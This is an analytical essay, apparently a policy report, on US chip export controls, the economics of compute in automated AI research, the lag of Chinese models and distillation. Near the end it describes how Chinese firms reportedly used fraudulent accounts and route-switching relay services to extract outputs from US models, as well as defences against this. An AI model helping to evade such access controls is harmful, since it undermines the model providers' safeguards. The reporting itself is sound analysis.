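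BIS opened the preamble of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by stating its aim, to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. It gave security reasons, writing that such models could support "military- and intelligence-related activities" such as developing more effective weapons, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation. Neither the summary nor this opening statement of aims mentions AI systems doing AI research, or a lead that grows. The phrase "advanced SI models" just means advanced AI models, because an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, had made "SI" the official term for AI.

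The restrictions BIS chose fit the compounding argument better than its stated reasons do. Leading developers train models on 100,000 chips or more. The limit of a few hundred is far lower, so it also covers the smaller clusters on which researchers run experiments, and it applies to running models as well as training them. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users of online shops and social media, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". That distinction works only if suppliers and regulators can tell what a customer is doing with the chips.

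The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts its own rules and consults other departments, but in its press release it described this rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy and security staff. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan that they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

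Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) calls the episode Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "Commerce coup". According to the paper, Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Commerce reportedly paused the inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS, and for months it held up sanctions that Bessent and others wanted. The rule followed leaks in November 2026 about Nvidia and Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List.

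These circumstances make it hard to attribute the change of policy to any theory of AI progress. Rhodium Group argue that recursive self-improvement is at the heart of the debate over controls, with Anthropic and many China hawks on one side and Huang and his allies on the other. That fairly describes the people trying to influence the government, but the government's own documents point to weapons, espionage and a loophole that had become embarrassing. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, welcomed the rule as a way to "protect America’s lead in the AI race", but he gave no reason to think that the lead would compound.

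### Bills in Congress

Because a rule can be withdrawn as quickly as it was issued, several members of Congress want to put tighter controls into law. Their prospects improved in November 2026, when anger at Nvidia spread through both parties, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). House and Senate leaders agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last consent they needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

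The main bill is the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose leading Senate supporter is Republican Jim Banks. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Trump already refuses to allow sales of those chips to China, but he could change his mind at any time, and the bill would make the refusal a legal obligation. A temporary ban would suit people who believe, as Amodei does, that the next year or two will decide the contest, but it would equally suit people who only want to keep the best chips out of a trade deal.

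The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, targets smuggling. It would require sellers to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location, and to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted to an unauthorized destination. The bill would make the existing performance limits harder to evade without changing them.

The MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines, has caused the most trouble abroad. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the US government would have 150 days to assess whether allied countries had matched its restrictions on selling and servicing this equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their companies' machines. Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the effort, argues that this is needed to stop China from developing its own chip industry. A ban on servicing could work sooner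 than a ban on new machines, because the machines already in Chinese factories need regular maintenance.

The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since June 2026, and ministers from Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden sided with it at a meeting on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales and that JPMorgan estimates the bill would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. A senior European official said the White House had answered complaints by calling the bill Congress's own initiative.

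None of the three bills had become law by 5 December 2026. Congressional leaders hoped to hold the final vote on the defence bill before the year-end recess. Until then, the negotiators could still remove the export controls from it, as they had removed the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

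## How more chips could speed up automated AI research

American officials have mostly defended the chip controls without using premise 2, the claim that compute sets the speed of automated AI research. AI developers state it more openly. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says that under full recursive self-improvement, the pace of progress would be "determined entirely by the availability of compute", or by how fast the AI systems find more efficient methods. In the second case, a laboratory with few chips could still advance, so the premise depends on how far good research can replace compute.

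### Labour and experiments

Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. AI research has two main inputs. Labour (L) covers thinking up ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Compute (K) here means the chip time that experiments use. A common formula for combining them is

R = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is total research effort and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. How easily one input can replace the other depends on ρ (rho). Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a laboratory that keeps its costs as low as possible will use about σ percent more compute per researcher.

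When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Between 0 and 1, they are complements. Extra researchers still help a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, but they cannot raise its research effort above a ceiling. At exactly 1, the formula becomes R = L^a × K^(1−a), which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, and the ceiling disappears. If a is one half, quadrupling the labour always doubles the research effort. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour could make up for almost any shortage of chips.

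Both views of AI research are plausible. Good researchers can get a lot out of small experiments, but some ideas need large ones.

### What a sevenfold compute gap is worth

Suppose developers in the leading country have seven times as much compute for research as those in the follower. (A later section examines the size of the real gap.) Both countries have the same number of human researchers, with equal skill. With a Cobb-Douglas function and a compute share of one half, the leader's research effort is √7, or about 2.6, times the follower's, which is much less than the sevenfold gap in compute because the human staffs are equal.

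Now suppose AI systems do all the labour, so a laboratory's supply of labour also depends on its compute. If both countries have equally good software, the leader can run seven times as many automated researchers and give each of them as many experiments as the follower does. This is equivalent to running seven copies of the follower's laboratory, so the leader's research effort is seven times as large, whatever the value of σ.

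But seven identical laboratories would often test the same ideas, so the leader would make fewer than seven times as many discoveries. A simple way to allow for this is to raise R to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, the leader's advantage is about 1.6 with human researchers and 2.6 with automated ones. The table gives the advantage for three values of σ, assuming that a is one half and that the follower's labour and compute are both 1.

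| σ | Human researchers | Full automation | Human researchers, with duplicated work | Full automation, with duplicated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 7 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 7 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

In every row, automation increases the advantage the leader gets from the same compute gap. The increase is largest when σ is low, because that is when having a human staff the same size as its rival's most limits how much the leader gains from its extra compute.

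The advantage would grow gradually as AI took over more of the work. If people and AI systems each did half the labour, and their work also combined according to a Cobb-Douglas function, the leader's advantage would be 7^0.75, or about 4.3, before any allowance for duplicated work. Better software could push the advantage above seven. If the leader's automated researchers needed half as many chips to run as the follower's, the leader would have fourteen times as many of them and, with a Cobb-Douglas function, about 9.9 times the research effort.

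A country's total stock of chips can also overstate its advantage. Chips used to serve customers are not available for research, and competing laboratories in the same country repeat one another's work if they keep their results secret.

### Bottlenecks and runaway progress

In the example, the software stays the same. The compounding-lead argument also requires that better software speed up the research that produces still better software. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out the conditions under which this feedback would run away.

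In their model, software of quality A improves at the rate θ × A^φ × R^λ. Here θ is a constant, and φ describes how hard new ideas are to find. If φ is below 1, each further improvement of, say, 10 percent takes more effort than the last. The power λ allows for duplicated work, like the 0.5 in the example. Feedback enters through labour: once AI systems do the research, better software lets the same chips run more of them, so L rises in step with A. Whitfill and Wu keep the number of chips fixed and ask when growth becomes explosive, which means that the growth rate itself rises without limit. The answer depends on σ:

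- If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + aλ > 1. This is harder to meet, because better software raises only the labour input.
- If σ is below 1, the condition is φ > 1.

The condition for σ below 1, that φ be above 1, is very demanding. It would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could already produce explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

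This creates a dilemma for the compounding-lead argument. If experiments are a hard bottleneck, seven times the chips still gives seven times the research effort, but better software adds little to later research, so progress does not run away. If experiments are not a hard bottleneck, progress can run away, but none of the three conditions depends on the number of chips, so a follower with a seventh of the compute can also take off, but later.

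In the Cobb-Douglas case of the same model, the time from full automation to explosive growth is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power λ. If the leader needed six months, a follower that started with the same software and a seventh of the chips would need three and a half years with λ = 1, or about 16 months with λ = 0.5. How long the follower would actually take depends partly on what it could copy in the meantime.

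The dilemma is less strict when σ is only slightly below 1. Research speed still has a ceiling, but it may be so high that better software could make research many times faster before the shortage of experiments prevented further gains.

### Estimates of σ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used a study of US manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch argued that if AI research were similar, acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had improved even tenfold. It said it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

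Tom Davidson replied to Epoch in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated how fast software could improve if a laboratory had unlimited labour but no additional chips, giving labour and compute equal weight. The results are multiples of today's speed:

| ρ | σ | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
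| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and doubts even one below 30. He therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, the bottleneck would hardly slow the early stages but could stop the acceleration once automated labour was at least 100,000 times the human contribution.

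He has several reasons for distrusting the manufacturing figure. The studies behind such figures typically compare workplaces whose ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two, while automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. AI researchers can test an idea on a small model first, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. When software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed.

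Davidson argues that experiments close in size to the largest training runs are not the bottleneck on algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If they were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is a good argument, but his range for σ comes from asking what researchers could do with unlimited help, which nobody has observed. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance of a smaller effect, in which software alone squeezes more than three years of AI progress into less than one.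 They put the chance of more than ten years at about 20 percent.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what laboratories buy. They collected figures on staff, pay, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If a laboratory responds by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs look like substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58 on this reasoning.

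Because larger models need larger experiments, they then measured compute by the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its biggest models, rather than by chip time. Each such experiment had become more expensive, even though computing had become cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

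The same data support nearly opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu took one press report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. They also filled in many salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

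The lower estimate poses a problem for premise 2. If the pace of research depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run that are sized in proportion to its largest models, extra chips do not automatically speed it up. A leader that has seven times the follower's compute, and uses seven times as much to train its largest models, can run no more of these experiments than the follower can. The leader gets better models, but its research does not necessarily go faster.

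Later papers have not settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. It also reports Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, a measure of the returns to research effort, for three fields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In the notation above, r is λ/(1 − φ), and if compute is no bottleneck, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. With a Cobb-Douglas function and a labour share of one half, r would have to exceed 2 if it measures the return to labour and compute together, so the estimates would fall just short. Davidson, however, considers the returns comfortably high enough for progress to accelerate when σ is 1.

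Compute for experiments is also only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists others: human labour for tasks that AI cannot do, data, the compute that automated researchers run on and the compute for training the next model. More chips help with the two kinds of compute, but not directly with data or the tasks that still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, so people remain a bottleneck until AI can do their part. In this model, software that only lets existing automated researchers run on less compute cannot remove that bottleneck, because the models also have to become capable of more tasks.

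### How much AI research AI systems already do

The published measurements come mostly from the developers. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026, the company asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output using its newest model with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

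Anthropic also gives each new model a fixed test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Because the size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code is, the test is useful for comparing models with one another and with people, but it doesn't measure how much faster real training would become.

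A more open-ended project came closer to real research. Anthropic asked its models to find a way for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of AI agents closed 97 percent. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. People chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents' solution also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which supports the view that laboratories still need large, expensive experiments.

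AI models are still weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged the best model's suggestion better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

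AI agents, which need chips to run, are doing a growing share of the research work at OpenAI. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, compares the hours worked by agents with those worked by the company's research staff. Until June, agents worked fewer hours than people. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human one. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest use had reached $23,000 a day by November. A laboratory short of chips could not run agents on this scale for many of its staff.

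In November OpenAI published a second set of measurements, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. OpenAI sorted research tasks by how long a person would need for them and estimated how often agents finished without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents completed 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If research follows a Cobb-Douglas function, or one that allows less substitution between tasks, the tasks at which agents fail increasingly limit how fast a laboratory can progress.

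These rates are far below what some benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that forecasters infer from benchmark scores. The inferred length was 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Unlike benchmark tasks, much research has neither clear instructions nor answers that a computer can check.

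### Whether AI research has become faster

More code and longer agent hours do not necessarily mean faster AI progress. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the public evidence after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called for ways to pace automated AI research. It found good evidence that automation was advancing quickly, but little on how much this was speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own measurements showed faster improvement since its Mythos models, while independent measurements by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August. IFP also thought full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. It still recommended tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, to give the US more time to deal with the risks.

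Stronger evidence of a speedup came in November from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is an index of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the rest of the case.

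METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation to be a plausible cause.

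Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave too little weight to the compute used for research, as distinct from training. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Once he counts that growth in compute, the share of the acceleration he attributes to AI falls below half. On his exponents, seven times the research compute with the same labour would make software progress about 2.4 times as fast. His result favours premise 2, since chips would have contributed much of a speedup that METR credits mainly to AI. But he assumed the exponents rather than estimating them from Anthropic's data.

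OpenAI's November data contain another hint that compute is a constraint. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong points out that researchers' use of AI had risen about 900 percent since July and they were changing far more code, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if researchers ran fewer but larger experiments, or used agents mainly for work that doesn't require experiments. In September OpenAI had reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but its supply of compute had also grown considerably, so neither report separates the effect of chips from that of better agents.

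Something closer to an experiment occurred in August 2026, when OpenAI limited work on Astra, its newest group of models, after early signs that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to one kind of Astra training fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved most of them to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. They evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, which counts against the idea that a modest number of chips is enough for every worthwhile experiment. The episode doesn't show how much they learned from those experiments, and a laboratory with fewer chips would presumably drop its least promising ones first.

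## Whether a lead would widen and last

If more chips speed up automated research, the country with more of them will move faster, but its lead could develop in three ways. The follower may stay the same number of months behind, it may fall further behind, or it may never catch up, however many chips it later gets. Strictly, only a growing lag is compounding. People who write about the race often switch between these outcomes. Anthropic writes of locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which suggests a constant lag, but in its favourable scenario for 2028 that lead is still growing. Aschenbrenner warns about being permanently left behind, which is the third outcome.

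### What a sevenfold gap is worth in time

Suppose that the quality of a country's best models depends only on how much computing its researchers have done so far, and that neither country learns anything from the other. One has always had seven times as much research compute, and in both the amount grows 2.5-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present total after T years, where

2.5^T = 7, so T = ln 7 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.1

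or about 25 months. Next year the answer will be the same, because both totals grow at the same rate. The lag is therefore constant.

Both inputs come from Epoch AI's data. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, and that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These are rough stand-ins because the growth rate is for the whole world, and the shares show where chips are, not who rents them or how many are used for research.

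A lead in chips is worth much more time when the supply of chips grows slowly, because the follower takes longer to reach any given total. In 2023 new capacity was growing about sixfold a year, and at that rate a sevenfold gap would be worth only 13 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, which would require compute to grow between three- and tenfold a year. At 2.5-fold growth, the same advantage is worth two and a half years.

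The lag does not depend on how efficiently research compute turns into better models, as long as the relationship is the same in both countries. If better models speed up research, the follower gets the same models, and the same acceleration from them, 25 months later. Compounding therefore widens the gap in ability but does not lengthen the lag.

A lead can grow if it starts out short. Suppose US and Chinese laboratories have equally good models when AI takes over research, and learn nothing from each other after that. The US laboratories still have seven times as much research compute, and research compute grows 2.5-fold a year in both countries.

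| Time the leader takes to reach a given level | Time the follower takes | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 21 months | 15 months |
| 12 months | 32 months | 20 months |
| 24 months | 48 months | 24 months |

The lag grows quickly and then levels off at about 25 months. (The follower's three and a half years in the previous section assumed that neither side added chips.) Strong feedback from software could let the leader make much more progress in its first six months, but the follower would still match that progress after 21 months. A lead of 12 to 24 months that is still growing, as in Anthropic's scenario, fits this pattern. It requires a large compute gap and very little copying, but not unlimited compounding.

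The lag can grow past 25 months only if the compute gap widens. If Chinese research compute only doubled each year while the American total grew 2.5-fold, a sevenfold gap would become 17-fold in four years, and the lag would rise from 2.8 to 4.1 years. A lead in AI could help widen the gap, because better models earn more money to spend on chips, and the controls stop Chinese developers from spending their own revenue in the same way. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert treats the long-term contest between closed models and freely downloadable ones as mainly a question of economics. He also thinks closed laboratories may gain by training on feedback from their users, which a developer with few customers would find hard to match.

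None of this makes a lead permanent. In each of these cases the follower eventually reaches the leader's current level, and if AI progress reaches a ceiling, the follower catches up completely. If Chinese chipmakers catch up within 10 to 15 years, as Amodei expects, the lag will shrink. To keep its lead permanently, the leader would have to use its advantage to hold the follower back, for example through military or economic pressure.

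### How far behind Chinese models are

Measured lags are much shorter than 25 months. Most estimates cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of each major open-weight model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind in 2026. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, when the company was 52 days behind.

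The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the frontier at its release. Amazon designs its own AI chips and has far easier access to compute than Moonshot does, so chips alone don't determine how close a company is to the frontier.

Other measures give longer lags. Using its own index of general ability, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Barry compared GLM-5.3, a model from China's Z.ai, with earlier closed models and found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions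 they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

All these estimates rely on public release dates. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If a US developer used a model internally for five months before releasing it, and a Chinese rival did so for one month, a public lag of three months would be an actual lag of seven. The estimates can also overstate the lag. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed, and those models don't appear in a ranking of open-weight models.

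Even a ten-month lag is less than half of what the simple model predicts. In that model, a three-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of only about 1.3 to one, and a nine-month lag to a gap of two to one. Either Chinese research compute has been worth 3.5 to 5.6 times its apparent amount, or the compute gap between the competing laboratories is smaller than the gap between the countries.

### Why the follower stays close

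The gap between individual laboratories may be smaller than the gap between the two countries, because several leading developers share the American compute and keep most of their results from one another, while a few firms may hold much of China's. If five US laboratories shared the American chips equally and two Chinese ones did the same with China's, each US laboratory would have 2.8 times the compute of each Chinese one, and the lag would be about 13 months. But this cannot explain how the smaller Chinese developers keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A tenfold gap would suggest a lag of 30 months, but Barry found GLM-5.3, made by Zhipu (now called Z.ai), to be six to seven months behind.

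Copying accounts for some of the rest. A developer who knows a method works can skip many of the failed experiments behind it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers built similar models within months, some with much less compute.

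Copying takes time, however. Even a developer who understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader would keep advancing. American laboratories can also learn from Chinese developers by reading their papers and taking apart their open models. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy what they need. Epoch AI therefore doubts that borrowed ideas make up for a tenfold compute gap.

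Researchers who change employers take methods with them, but this probably helps the US more than China at present. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for price differences, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

Stealing a leading model's weights would remove the lag almost at once, which is why Aschenbrenner stressed securing the laboratories. China would then have an equal model and a seventh of the compute, as in the table above. It would fall behind again, needing 21 months to match the leader's next six months of progress. China would gain a year or two from one theft, but repeated thefts could keep the lag short indefinitely. Chips would then matter mainly because they determine how many copies of the stolen model China could run.

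### Distillation

The most disputed explanation for China's progress is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Originally, the term meant training the weaker model to match the probabilities that the stronger one assigned to each possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies selling access to their models don't reveal enough for this, so rivals work from the finished text. They send the stronger model many questions, discard the poor answers and use the rest as training examples. They can also have the stronger model grade their own model's work.

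AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a small academic case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of chips because a single expensive query can be reused many times.

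Commercial use is much larger. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert estimates in Interconnects that MiniMax and Moonshot could have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is enough to noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training. He thinks DeepSeek's share would have had a negligible effect.

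In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made a broader accusation, naming the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and calling distillation the "critical core" of how they develop models. The three US security agencies describe a grey market of relay services, known as transfer stations, that disguise where requests come from, and software that switches routes when a US company blocks one. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They advise American developers to watch for suspicious use, share what they find and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful.

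The advisory is better evidence that distillation took place than of how much it achieved. The agencies infer distillation's central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies made but not how much worse their models would have been without it. Some details are also hard to reconcile. The list of models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after both had come out, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

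China rejected the accusations the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes Mao Ning of the foreign ministry, who attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that US companies use too. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

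A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial even to the later stages of training at Chinese laboratories.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to the best models with several times less compute, though not ten times less. It bases this partly on Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. If distillation is worth three or four times as much compute, the 25-month lag in the simple model falls to between 7 and 11 months. That is close to the 8 to 10 months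 measured on private benchmarks, but the match may be a coincidence, because copied ideas and the distribution of chips among firms must also affect the lag.

Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. A student with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

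The larger obstacle is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that the big gains in ability come from this stage and that distilled examples mostly give it a starting point. Lambert similarly argues that a model has to learn from its own attempts, so a developer cannot substitute Claude's, and that generating those attempts takes up most of the compute. A shortage of chips therefore matters a great deal at this stage, and distillation does little to make up for it.

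The autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of how much Chinese laboratories depended on distillation. Anthropic and other US developers strengthened their defences against it, and for about two months Chinese companies released only smaller, cheaper models. Many observers concluded that the laboratories had depended on copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports scored 55 on a widely used index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. A Chinese commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), treats the release as a counterexample to the idea that China's models rely entirely on distillation, and cites Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came from original design changes. The release does count against the strongest version of that idea. But Moonshot could have collected its data before the defences improved, or found a way round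 them, and K3.1 Pro builds on a model that the US agencies say learned partly from Claude.

### If the leader keeps its best models private

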